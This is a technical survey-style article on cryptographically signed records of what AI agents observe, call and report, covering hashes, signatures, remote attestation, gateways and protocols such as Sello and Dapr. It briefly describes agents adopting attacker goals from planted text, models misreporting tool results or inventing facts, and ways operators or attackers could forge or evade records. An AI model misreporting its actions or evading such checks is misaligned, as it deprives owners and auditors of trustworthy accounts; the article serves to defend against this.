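# Signed attestation of what AI agents observe and report

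## What an agent observes, does and reports, and what a signature adds

Signed attestation of AI agents is a set of techniques for recording what an agent observed and did, with a cryptographic signature that lets people who were not present check who made the record and whether anyone has altered it since. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools in a loop. It can search a database, run a program or place an order, and at the end it tells someone in ordinary sentences what it found and did. Most of the techniques, including digital signatures, remote checks on a computer's software and public append-only logs, were in use before agents. Small projects and draft specifications began applying them to agents' tool calls between 2024 and 2026.

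### The agent loop and the parties around it

The runtime, which engineers also call the harness, is the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call request, which is only text containing the name of a tool and some arguments. The runtime carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt under the same call identifier, and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final message to the user, which ends the turn.

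So the model learns about a stock level or a file only from text that the runtime puts into its prompt. If the runtime inserted a false tool output, the model would base its report on it. The closing message is generated text too. In Bolin's example it reads "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the loop he describes has no step that compares this sentence with the files on disk. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, so a later report may rest on a condensed version of what a tool returned.

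The operator runs the runtime and the machines under it. The owner is the party the agent acts for. If a manufacturer rents a purchasing agent from a software vendor, the manufacturer is the owner and the vendor is the operator. Called services are the outside systems that answer the agent's calls, and they usually belong to a third party. A verifier checks evidence about the agent against expected values and states a result. The verifier could be the owner's auditor or a program that the auditor trusts.

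### Why the usual trace is weak evidence

Most operators already keep a trace, which is a log of prompts, tool calls and outputs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) lists Langfuse, LangSmith, Helicone, Braintrust and AgentOps among the products that collect traces from inside the agent's own process. These traces are good for debugging but are poor evidence in a dispute, because the party whose conduct is in question wrote them. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads may also influence the code that writes the trace, and an operator can edit the trace to hide something before the owner sees it. Figuera is promoting his own protocol, but these problems with traces do not depend on it.

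Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording agent runs for their survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust*. The descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared mention no signing, attestation or other protection that would expose later tampering, so in their view a trace is only as trustworthy as whoever holds it. They found the works by following citations from fifteen starting works, and they warn that something missing from the collection may still exist. Figuera, for example, describes seven other projects that sign receipts of agent actions. The survey is better evidence about the research literature than about the full range of products on sale.

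Wang and colleagues also sort the links in a trace by how they came about. The runtime emits some as events happen ("instrumented"), a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, for instance by citing a source in its answer. They rate declared links as the weakest. Instrumented links are better, but they still come from software that the operator controls. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a separate component signs every call that needs a credential. The design labels file edits and other local actions as "runtime-reported", so that readers can see that the only evidence for them comes from the agent's own harness.

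### One report, five claims

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent writes: "the supplier's system shows 412 units in stock, so I ordered 200". That sentence contains five claims.

1. The agent queried the supplier's system.
2. The system answered 412.
3. 412 units exist.
4. The agent placed the order.
5. 200 was a sensible number given 412.

The query and the order are exchanges between two computers, and either side could have recorded them. A record can capture the answer of 412 exactly, but even a perfect record can't show whether the warehouse holds 412 units, because the supplier's database may be a week out of date or count damaged stock.

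The word "so" adds the claims that the 412 was the reason for the 200 and that it was a good reason. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two, since a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. They add that a log normally cannot establish even the influence. To find out whether the agent would have ordered 200 units if the answer had been 90, someone has to replay the run with that answer or trace how information flowed through the run.

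### Hash, signature and message authentication code

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing 412 to 413 gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Nobody has published a way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A party that kept only the hash of the supplier's answer can therefore recognize the answer when someone produces it later.

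However, a hash does not show who computed it, so an operator can change the stored answer to 500 and compute a new matching hash. A hash also does not hide a guessable answer. Anyone who knows the product code and expects a number below 10,000 can hash every candidate and see which one matches.

To make a digital signature, the signer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature over given data, and anyone with the public key can check it. *Digital Signatures*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two assurances that a signature gives, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, of February 2023, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence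 of who made it. If the supplier signs its answer, the manufacturer can show that answer to an auditor, and the supplier will find it hard to deny signing it. These assurances depend on the private key staying secret. They also don't cover whether the answer is true, since a supplier can sign a wrong stock count.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single secret key. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* explains that the originator and the intended receivers must establish that key between them. The same key makes the code and checks it, so anyone who can check a MAC could also have made it. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer share a key, and the supplier attaches a MAC to "412". The manufacturer has good reason to believe the supplier sent the message, because it knows that it did not write the message itself. An auditor can't tell from the MAC which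 of them wrote it, because both had the key.

Some agent receipts use MACs. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime makes a receipt for each tool call and protects it with HMAC, a type of MAC, to catch a model that misreports its own results. If the model claims five search results and the receipt records three, the checking software finds the mismatch. That is enough for an operator policing its own model. Figuera correctly objects that such receipts give the owner no defense against a dishonest operator, but the two designs are meant to counter different adversaries. Replacing the MAC with a signature under the runtime's own key would let outsiders check the receipt, but the operator could still sign anything it liked.

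### One fixed byte form

Signatures and hashes cover bytes, and the same information can take many byte forms. JSON, the text format that most tools use for their answers, is generous in this respect. Here are two versions of the supplier's answer:

`{"sku":"A-17","quantity":412}`

`{ "quantity": 412.0, "sku": "A-17" }`

Most programs treat these as the same answer, but their hashes differ. If the supplier signs one version and the verifier's software rebuilds the other, the check fails even though nobody has tampered with anything.

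One remedy is to convert every version to a single canonical form before signing. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) sets out a method for JSON. It removes the whitespace between elements, writes each number in one way (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002), sorts each object's properties by name, keeps lists in their original order and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both versions above then become `{"quantity":412,"sku":"A-17"}`, which is 29 bytes.

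The rule treats numbers as double-precision values, which hold every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, so anyone recording larger order numbers should write them as strings. It also leaves Unicode text unchanged, so an accented letter that two systems encode differently will produce two different hashes. The older JSON Web Signature format avoids these problems by encoding the original bytes as a plain string and signing that. Rundgren and colleagues see a drawback in this, because the data is no longer an ordinary JSON object that people and logging tools can read directly.

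### A small signed record

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a receipt with six parts: an identifier, the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result, the time and a signature. A wrapper between the agent and its tools collects the data, and a separate service signs the receipt. Figuera's receipts also carry an identifier for the agent, a status and an identifier for the signing key. With all these fields, a record of the stock query could look like this:

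| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | `r-0817` | Lets a report or another record refer to this call |
| Agent | Hash of the agent's access token | Ties the call to one agent and the permission it held |
| Tool | `get_stock`, supplier's system | Names what the agent called |
| Arguments hash | SHA-256 of `{"sku":"A-17"}` | Fixes the question |
| Result hash | SHA-256 of `{"quantity":412,"sku":"A-17"}` | Fixes the answer |
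| Status | `success` | Separates an answer from an error or a refusal |
| Time | `2026-10-07T09:14:03Z` | Dates the call by the signer's own clock |
| Key identifier | `k-3` | Points to the public key for the check |
| Signature | Computed over the canonical bytes of all the other fields | Ties the record to the holder of `k-3` |

To check the record, a verifier sets the signature aside, puts the remaining fields into canonical form and tests the signature against the public key for `k-3`. It then needs the supplier's answer from whoever kept a copy, so that it can hash the answer and compare the result with the hash in the record. If nobody kept a copy, the verifier can only guess possible answers and test them. Figuera accepts this limit because hashes keep a receipt small (467 bytes in his implementation, however large the call) and reveal less. Basu instead has the runtime copy selected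 facts, such as counts, prices and dates, into the receipt, where software can compare them directly with the model's sentence. Signing takes little time in either case. On a laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to encrypt and sign a receipt, excluding the time to send it to a public log.

The order needs a separate record, with 200 in the arguments and the supplier's confirmation in the result. Nothing in the two records connects the 412 to the 200. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for a record that also links each tool call to the request that started it, the permission and policy that applied, and any validation or escalation. This would help an auditor check whether the agent was allowed to order 200 units, but not whether 200 was a sensible number. Designs such as *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, include a hash of the previous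 entry in each entry, which exposes later changes to the sequence.

With both records, the owner knows that the holder of `k-3` stated that the query, the answer and the order took place. If `k-3` belongs to the operator, this is still only the operator's word, but the operator cannot later deny it or quietly revise it. The signature identifies the key but not the software that used it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) states that anyone who has taken over the runtime can make it sign false records, and that no signature check will catch them. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares the signed record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

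### The roles of remote attestation

Remote attestation is the established way to find out what software a distant computer is running. Its common vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is an informational document with the consensus of the IETF community, although people sometimes call it an internet standard. It defines roles and messages but doesn't specify a data format.

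Suppose the manufacturer will accept the vendor's records only if they come from release 4.2 of the runtime, which its auditor has examined. The vendor's machine, the *attester*, produces *evidence*, a set of claims about its own state, such as a hash of the runtime software it has loaded. The evidence should match the *reference values*, in this case the hash of release 4.2, which the runtime's publisher could supply. An *endorsement* is a secure statement, typically from the hardware's maker, that the machine can collect and sign such claims properly. The *verifier* applies a policy to appraise the evidence against the reference values and endorsement, then issues an *attestation result*. The manufacturer, as the *relying party*, applies its own policy to the result and decides whether to honor the order.

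Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into an environment that is examined and one that examines it, and claims normally come from the second. One layer of the machine measures the next before starting it, and the design has to prevent the measured software from giving false information to the software that measures it. An ordinary agent trace lacks this separation, but hardware can provide it, for instance through an isolated area of a processor that signs a statement of the code it runs.

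The vocabulary does not restrict what the claims contain, so an agent's action record can also serve as evidence. Sokolov proposes binding the record to evidence about the machine and appraising both together. A reviewer could then find that an action was properly authorized but ran on a different platform from the one the operator claimed.

However, Birkholz and colleagues let one entity hold several roles. A vendor could run the attester, publish the reference values and operate the verifier, and the manufacturer would again have to take the vendor's word. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore objects to "verified" as a label on its own, and asks anyone who uses it to name the validator, the source of the evidence, how separate the validator is from the actor, and where checking stopped.

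## Attesting a message and attesting the process that produced it

When the signature on the stock record verifies, an auditor learns that someone able to use the private key for `k-3` signed those exact bytes. This is *message attestation*, and it does not show how the bytes were produced. *Process attestation* is the claim that identified software, in an identified state, produced the bytes. A hash usually identifies the software, as with release 4.2 of the vendor's runtime. The state includes anything else that could change what the program does, such as its settings or the model weights it has loaded.

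Process attestation must also link the software to the record. Otherwise the vendor could run release 4.2 on one machine, present evidence about that machine, and produce its records on another.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for determining who is responsible for a request received over a network. The logic can express both kinds of attestation. Its *principals* include people, machines, programs and keys. "A says s" means that a verifier may proceed as though A had made the statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that if A says something, the verifier can believe that B says it too.

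A company can't talk to a computer directly, so the reasoning always starts from a channel, such as a signing key. A valid signature on the stock record gives:

`k-3 says "the supplier's system answered 412"`

To replace `k-3` with the vendor's name, the verifier needs `k-3 ⇒ Vendor`, which usually comes from a certificate signed by an authority that the verifier already trusts to name the vendor's keys. The verifier then has "Vendor says the system answered 412". The logic has no general rule for deleting "Vendor says" and keeping the rest. The one exception is that if A says B speaks for A, then B does speak for A, because A is free to appoint its own representatives.

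The stock record is a quotation, because the vendor's runtime reports what the supplier's system returned. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, this is `Vendor | Supplier says 412`. They warn that the quoting party could be mistaken or lying.

They treat programs in a similar way. A machine M computes the hash D of a program before running it, and `M as D says s` stands for a statement s by that program on that machine. By their definition this is another quotation, with the machine quoting the program. Each machine in their system holds a permanent private key. On starting, it creates a new key for the operating system it is about to load, and signs a statement that the new key speaks for that system on that machine. The hardware then has to hide the permanent key until the next restart, because one operating system could otherwise use it to impersonate another. If `k-3` were a new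 key of this sort and K_M the machine's permanent key, the verifier could reason as follows:

`K_M says (k-3 ⇒ M as D)`

`k-3 says "the supplier's system answered 412"`

`therefore M as D says "the supplier's system answered 412"`

The last line is a process attestation. It identifies the program, but the word "says" is still there.

With a certified key, one certificate covers every later record for as long as the software protects that key. Sokolov instead links each record separately, by putting a hash of the recorded outcome into the machine's quote, a hardware-signed statement of what the machine has loaded. In his test, the check failed when he presented a different outcome under the same quote. This protects against changes made after the quote, but a runtime that wrote a false outcome before requesting the quote would still have received a valid one.

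### Which program it is, or what it does

A hash identifies which program ran, but the manufacturer wants to know how the program behaves. If the vendor corrects a spelling mistake in release 4.2, the hash changes and the auditor's approval no longer applies. Lampson and colleagues address this by treating a program as anything that obeys a given specification, so several versions with different hashes can speak for the same program name. An authority could also check a program for viruses and then certify that its hash speaks for a group called `trustedSW`.

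In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble proposed attesting a platform's behavior rather than hashes of its software. They argued that a party relying on hashes would in theory have to examine every operating system at every patch level, but in practice would accept a few mainstream configurations and reject the rest. Hashes also reveal exactly what software a machine runs, which makes it easier to attack. Under their proposal, a platform would attest a property, such as strict separation between processes, and a trusted third party would certify which configurations have it. A useful property for an agent's runtime would be that it writes each tool result to the record before passing it to the model.

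In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz instead ran the program inside a virtual machine for its programming language. The verifier identifies the virtual machine by its hash, and the virtual machine enforces rules on the program as it runs. Bechtold noted in *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) that both proposals would let a platform keep its detailed configuration private.

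Neither removes the need for judgment. Sadeghi and Stüble concede that determining the properties of a real configuration is "difficult, if not impossible", so the manufacturer would be relying on a certifier's opinion instead of a hash it can't interpret. The approach also suits ordinary code better than a language model. A virtual machine can enforce a rule that the runtime never sends payment credentials to an unlisted address, but nobody knows how to determine from a model's weights whether it will ever invent a delivery date.

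### From a valid signature to a true report

Suppose the manufacturer wants to conclude from a valid signature that its agent's factual claims are true. The argument needs six premises.

| Premise | Support from message attestation | Support from process attestation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the named party can use the key | None; the check takes this for granted | Some, if the hardware reserves the key for the attested software |
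| 2. That party signed exactly this record, at about this time | Full for the bytes; the time needs a further check | The same |
| 3. The software using the key was the software claimed | None | Direct |
| 4. That software recorded faithfully and in full what came in and went out | None | Some, if a competent person has examined the software |
| 5. What came in was true | None | None |
| 6. The agent's words match the record | None | None |

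A certificate can name the vendor as the owner of `k-3`, but it can't show that no former employee kept a copy of the private key. Process attestation helps if the hardware created the key and lets only release 4.2 use it, because then even the vendor's staff can't sign a record by hand.

The evidence for faithful recording is indirect. The attestation establishes that the program was release 4.2, and the auditor's review establishes that release 4.2 records what it receives. If the auditor missed a bug, or an attacker altered the program in memory after the machine had measured it, the hash would still match. Sadeghi and Stüble describe the second problem in the trusted computing hardware of their day, which could attest only to a machine's initial state. A review of release 4.2 also doesn't cover calls the vendor makes from another machine.

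If one of the premises is false, the report may still be true, but the signature is no longer a reason to believe it. If the six premises were independent and the auditor were 95% sure of each, the auditor could be only about 74% sure that all six were true. Process attestation that made the third premise certain would raise this to about 77%.

### Four ways a valid record can mislead

**A swapped model behind an unchanged key.** The vendor promised a model that the auditor had tested, then switched to a cheaper one. The runtime still signs with `k-3`, and every signature verifies. Message attestation does not reveal that the software differs from what was claimed (premise 3). Process attestation can reveal the switch if the measurements include the model.

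Sokolov tried this on a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores hashes of what a machine loads and signs them. When he changed the entry for the model, the signature was still valid but the entry no longer matched its reference value, and the checking program returned "Contested". The test shows that the check works as designed. It doesn't show whether a determined operator could get around it, because the entry was a placeholder rather than a hash of real weights, and an emulator has no protected hardware. Sokolov adds that not all current deployments measure the model. If the runtime sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, measuring the runtime's machine would not cover the model.

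**A genuine machine fed false data.** Release 4.2 runs unmodified on a sound machine and correctly records the supplier's answer that 412 units are in stock, but the warehouse holds 90. Both kinds of attestation succeed because neither checks the premise that is false here, that the incoming data was true (premise 5). A dishonest vendor could exploit this by connecting the genuine runtime to an imitation of the supplier's system.

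Hostile instructions in the incoming data are a more serious version of the problem. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent that adopts an attacker's goals from text it reads during a task. Its access token remains valid and the hash of its model still matches. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor, would keep running the agent correctly. The paper concludes that present mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content. An auditor therefore cannot treat a correct hash as evidence that the agent was still working for its owner.

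**A correct program and an old answer.** Suppose somebody submits yesterday's signed record again today. The bytes are the same, so the signature verifies, and any process evidence attached to the record still matches release 4.2. But the party did not sign it at about this time (premise 2). The standard defense is a *nonce*, a value meant for one use only. The verifier can send a new nonce with each request and look for it under the signature. In the scheme of Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, a gateway keeps a set N of used nonces. It treats a request with nonce n and time t as fresh only if

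n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max,

and adds n to N once it has accepted the request. The proof must cover the nonce, since an attacker could otherwise attach a new one to an old proof. Sokolov's checker likewise rejected an old quote that he presented against a new nonce.

How strict the check has to be depends on what the record is for. An answer about stock that is a minute old does little harm, but a repeated order buys another 200 units. In 1992, Lampson and colleagues similarly held that statements that establish identity need only be recent, while a command must take effect at most once.

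A nonce does not help if release 4.2 caches answers and returns yesterday's 412 for today's query, because the runtime then signs a new record containing today's nonce and a day-old number. If the record presents the number as a new reply from the supplier, the software has not recorded it faithfully (premise 4). If the record marks the number as cached, it is accurate, though the number may be out of date.

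An agent can report something false even when its model ran correctly. Suppose it reports that the supplier promised delivery on Friday, although no tool returned a delivery date. The vendor ran the promised model on the promised machine, and the model generated that sentence. Even a mathematical proof that this model produced this output from this prompt would be valid. But the agent's words don't match the record, so premise 6 fails, and somebody has to compare the two to find that out. Rerunning the model is a poor substitute, because a model's output is usually partly random and a second run may give a different sentence. Sokolov's binding shows only that a particular outcome went with a particular machine state, not that the model would produce it again.

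### Evidence of identity, delegation, authorization and execution

An attested runtime can also place an order that nobody allowed. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández sort evidence about agents by the claim it supports. Applied to the order of 200 units, their scheme looks like this:

| Evidence of | Claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who or what the agent is | A certificate for the agent's key |
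| Delegation | What authority a principal transferred to it | The manufacturer's signed permission to buy parts |
| Authorization | This request satisfies the policy in this context | A check that 200 units of A-17 are within today's limit |
| Execution | What action the runtime carried out | A receipt for the call that reached the supplier |

They also list audit evidence, which supports tracing the history afterwards.

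Proving one row of the table doesn't prove the next. The agent's certificate doesn't show that the manufacturer delegated anything to it, and a general permission to buy parts doesn't show that this order is within the limit. Lampson and colleagues had already defined delegation so that B can make statements as "B for A" only after a principal A permits B to act on its behalf and B explicitly accepts. They suggest that the delegation should expire after about 30 minutes unless A renews it. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorized which agent for which action at the third or fourth step of a delegation chain.

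Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández focus on authorization. In their model, a request names the agent, the action, the resource, the context, the policy version, a nonce and a time. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to prove four things together to the gateway without revealing the private details: that it knows the secret behind its identifier, that the request matches a published hash, that the context matches another published hash, and that the policy accepts the combination. Each condition blocks a particular substitution. For example, without the condition on the request, a proof made for 200 washers could authorize 200 engines.

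A valid proof still leaves a gap between the request that the gateway approved, q_auth, and the request that the runtime carries out, q_exec:

VerifyAuth = 1 does not imply q_exec = q_auth.

The runtime could obtain approval for 200 units and order 2,000. The agent makes the proof before the action, so the proof can't constrain the action. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest remote attestation, TEEs or execution receipts to address this. Process attestation would help if the auditor had confirmed that release 4.2 sends only approved requests. The supplier's signed confirmation of the quantity is only an attested message, but it would also be good evidence because the supplier received the order and is not under suspicion.

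Two more problems remain even if the runtime sends exactly what the gateway approved. Circumstances can change between the check and the action, for example if the manufacturer cancels a production run. The encoded policy may also differ from the intended one. If the manufacturer meant to allow 200 units a week but the rule allows 200 units an order, an agent could buy 400 units in a week by placing two orders, each with a valid proof.

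The work is at an early stage, and its full title calls it a hypothesis and proof of concept. The prototype took about 0.35 seconds to make a proof and 0.31 seconds to check one, including program startup. The prototype covers the agent's secret, a hash of the whole plan and a fixed policy, but leaves out the context and any link to execution. The paper gives informal security arguments instead of full proofs, and no independent party has audited the circuit that encodes the rules.

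### Is process attestation just another signed message?

A skeptic could say that process attestation is only message attestation by somebody else. The vendor's key signs the record, a chip's key signs a statement about the software, and the chip maker's certificate authenticates the chip's key. Each of these is a signed message that could be false.

The 1992 logic supports the skeptic. `M as D says s` depends on M's own statement that it is running D, and Lampson and colleagues accept that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust its report of which program it is running. Sokolov agrees that hardware attestation only changes what has to be trusted. The manufacturer now has to rely on the chip maker's endorsements, the verifier's independence, and how both manage their keys and supply chains.

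Moving trust from the vendor to the chip maker is useful when their interests differ. The vendor saves money if it can substitute a cheaper model without the customer noticing. The chip maker normally gains nothing from the substitution, will usually have certified the chip long before the customer's order, and could lose many customers if caught certifying falsehoods. To pass off the wrong software, the vendor would need the chip maker's help, a key extracted from the chip, or a flaw in the chip or the measured software.

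This reply is convincing against lies but weaker against mistakes. The vendor may have the machine in its own building and plenty of time to look for a flaw. A flaw in a widely used chip would undermine the records of every operator that relies on it. The reply also fails if one company, such as a cloud provider, designs the chip, runs the agent on it and appraises the evidence.

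## Who signs the record: the runtime, a gateway or the called service

So far the vendor has held `k-3`, the key that signs the stock record. Several other parties take part in the exchange or relay it, and any of them could sign a record of it. They differ in how much of the query they see and in who would have to be dishonest for a false record to have a valid signature.

| Signer | What it sees of the stock query | Who could get a false record signed |
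|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt and the model's request to call `get_stock` | The provider |
| Runtime | The request, the call and the answer | The vendor, or an attacker who takes over the agent's software |
| Vendor's gateway | The traffic that passes through it | The vendor |
| Supplier | The call that arrived and the answer it sent | The supplier, or someone who steals its key |
| Runtime and supplier together | Both ends of the call | The vendor and the supplier acting together |

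The runtime can record the most activity, but the vendor controls the runtime. The called service is independent of the vendor but can record only the calls it receives, so its record can't cover a file the agent edited or a second service the agent consulted.

### Signatures from inside the agent

The model is a poor place to keep the signing key, because a key in its prompt would be text like any other, and an attacker who can plant instructions could try to make the model print it. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) is a proxy that signs tool receipts outside the agent's process. Its library has no function for signing model prose or untrusted text from a tool.

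The provider that serves the model can sign its output. Two of the four model vendors reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) do this. Anthropic signs Claude's thinking blocks, and Google signs both the thinking and the function calls of Gemini 3. When the runtime sends a signed block back, the provider can check that its own model generated it, but an outside auditor can't. For a tool call, these signatures cover at most the request, because the provider learns the called service's answer from the runtime.

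Several small projects record calls at the runtime instead. Help Net Security's *Asqav* describes a free Python library of the same name that developers build into the agent's program. The library signs each action and chains each entry to the one before. It normally signs through the project's online API, with a local mode for when the API is unreachable. The library's author claims that verification fails if someone omits an entry. That is true of an entry cut from the middle of the chain, but an action that the program never submitted for signing leaves no gap.

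Signet, another signing library, signs inside the agent's own program in its basic mode. Its publisher, Prismer-AI, states that the resulting receipt proves that a given key signed an intention to call a given tool, but not that the tool's server executed the call. In its integration with OpenAI's Agents SDK, Signet signs only the tool's name, because the SDK doesn't yet expose the arguments. The record would show a call to `get_stock` but not which product the agent asked about.

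Signet stores keys in a folder that only the user's account can read, but a coding agent that runs commands under that account can read it too. A passphrase protects the keys by default, although users can turn the passphrase off for automated builds.

Better designs keep the key away from code that might misbehave. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the runtime holds the key and the model never sees it, so the model can't make a receipt for a call that never happened. *InterSAGE* gives the key to a protected component, the kernel, and the agent's application code has to request each signature from it. But if the kernel signs whatever the application code sends, an attacker who controls that code can get false records signed without having the key. And if the vendor administers the kernel, the manufacturer still has to trust the vendor unless it also has process evidence about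 the kernel.

### Gateways and proxies

A gateway is a separate program that the agent's traffic has to pass through. It can block forbidden calls and sign a record of the traffic or of its own decisions. As Waldrep explains in *Mediator Receipts*, an agent that is following planted instructions may send a bad request, but it can't rewrite the gateway's record of it, because the agent never holds the gateway's key.

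Waldrep develops Pipelock, a gateway of this kind, so he has a product to promote, but he is frank about its limits. To keep Pipelock separate from the agent, the operator has to run it under a different user account, in a separate Kubernetes pod or behind similar isolation. If the two share an account, Waldrep classes the receipts with those the agent signs itself. He plans to add signing by a third party outside the operator's control but has not shipped it.

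A gateway also can't attest to content it can't read, and the connection between the runtime and the supplier is normally encrypted. According to Pipelock's product page, the gateway checks only the hostname and URL of such a connection unless the operator turns on interception, which lets it decrypt the contents. Without interception, the vendor's gateway could sign a record that the agent contacted the supplier, but not that the answer was 412. Interception would let the gateway read the answer, but also change it before passing it on.

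Many gateways sign their decision about a call instead of the service's answer. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) sets out a format for this. It is an individual Internet-Draft and has no formal standing as a standard. Farley's reference software is a proxy between the agent and a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for agents' tool calls. The proxy checks each call against a policy and signs the result, such as "allow" or "deny". An "allow" for the order of 200 units is evidence that the order was authorized, but Farley forbids verifiers to read it as proof that the order went out. To provide evidence of that, the gateway has to issue a second receipt after the call returns.

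A decision receipt can also list what the decision rested on. The vendor's gateway might state that the manufacturer's budget office had confirmed the funds. But the gateway writes the whole receipt, so it can name any authority it likes. Farley lets a verifier count the claim as independent only if all of these hold:

- the budget office signed the claim;
- the verifier obtained the office's public key from somewhere other than the receipt;
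- the verifier has its own grounds for believing that the gateway's side doesn't control that key;
- the signature verifies.

Even then, the office signed a general statement about funds, not this particular order, so a gateway could attach the same statement to fifty receipts.

Other gateways are in a similar position. Attested Intelligence's gateway signs a receipt for every MCP tool call and packages the receipts so that an auditor can check them offline. The agent holds no keys, but Figuera, who is promoting a rival design, points out that the signing component sits inside the operator's trust boundary. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the gateway on a different machine from the agent and authenticates each user's messages with a MAC. A MAC is faster than a signature, but it would let the vendor fabricate an instruction from the manufacturer's buyer. The paper's remedy is to give each user a private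 key.

The kind of signer a product offers isn't always obvious. In Microsoft's *offline verifiable receipts*, a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, an adapter checks each tool call against a policy and signs a receipt. The sample code passes the signing key to the adapter in the same Python program that submits the calls. If the agent also runs in that program, the runtime is the signer, regardless of the adapter's name.

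### Dapr 1.18, a shipped case of operator-side signing

Dapr is an open-source runtime for applications whose parts run on many machines, and operators can run AI agents on it. Version 1.18, of June 2026, added signatures to the histories of its workflows, which are sequences of steps that can resume after a crash. Dapr's *Workflow history signing* describes the mechanism. Each application has a helper process, the sidecar, with its own private key and a certificate that names the application. After each step the sidecar signs

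SHA-256(d ‖ e),

where e is a hash of the new events, d is the hash of the previous signature entry, and ‖ joins the two. Dapr checks the whole chain whenever it loads the workflow, and stops a running workflow if somebody has altered its history. When a different application completes a step, that application's sidecar has to sign a statement that ties the input and output to the specific request.

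*Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's announcement of the release, presents these signatures as a way to establish who took part in a workflow as well as what happened. The chief technology officer of Diagrid, the main contributor to Dapr, told Techzine that organizations need to prove what happened in a "tamper-proof" way. The signatures expose changes by an intruder who can write to the database but has no sidecar's key. They give much less assurance against falsification by the operator, because in a standard installation the service that issues the certificates belongs to the same deployment as the applications. An operator could therefore issue itself the certificates needed to sign a false history.

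Dapr's workflow signing is still a preview feature and is off by default. It is awkward for long-term records because the root certificate lasts one year by default, and if the operator replaces it with one based on a new key, Dapr can no longer verify workflows signed under the old certificate.

### Sello: the called service signs

Figuera gives the signing key to a party that the vendor doesn't control. In his protocol, Sello, each service the agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. This is a public, append-only log whose operator can't change past entries unnoticed.

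The supplier needs the manufacturer's public key to encrypt the receipt. It may never have dealt with the manufacturer directly, and if the agent handed over the key, a dishonest vendor could substitute its own. Sello puts the manufacturer's key inside the authorization token that the agent presents with each call. The issuer signs the token, so replacing the key would invalidate the signature.

The stock query then works like this:

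1. The agent sends the query with its token. The supplier checks the issuer's signature and takes the manufacturer's encryption key from the token.
2. The supplier answers the query or refuses it.
3. The supplier writes a receipt with an identifier derived from the token, the type of call, a hash of the question, a hash of the answer, the outcome and the time.
4. The supplier encrypts the receipt to the manufacturer's key and signs the encrypted receipt together with a readable header. The header identifies the supplier's signing key and the log, and contains a hash of the token.
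5. The supplier sends the signed receipt to a log named in the token, and the log returns a proof that it has included the entry.

To find its receipts, the manufacturer hashes the token and queries each log for entries with that hash. It accepts only entries that pass five checks. The header must name the log that returned the entry. The proof of inclusion must match a state of the log that independent witnesses have signed. A registry must list the signing key as the supplier's, the signature must verify under that key, and the manufacturer's private key must decrypt the contents. These checks do not show that the log returned every receipt it held.

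Figuera assumes a strong adversary that controls the agent, the runtime, the network path and all of the operator's own logging. The adversary can also read the whole public log and submit anything to it, but it does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's private key. Under those assumptions, the vendor cannot invent a receipt from the supplier.

His list of assumptions leaves out the token issuer's key. If the vendor issued the tokens, it could make a second token containing its own encryption key and use that for calls it wanted to hide, and the manufacturer would not know which hash to search for. So the manufacturer, or someone independent of the vendor, has to issue the tokens. A receipt also identifies the token, not the program that used it. If the supplier requires only the token, an employee of the vendor could copy it, order 200 units by hand and get a genuine receipt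 in the agent's name.

Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest and uncompromised. This assumption is of limited help. An honest carrier can contradict a false account of a delivery, but only the supplier handles the stock query, so the reliability of that record depends entirely on the supplier.

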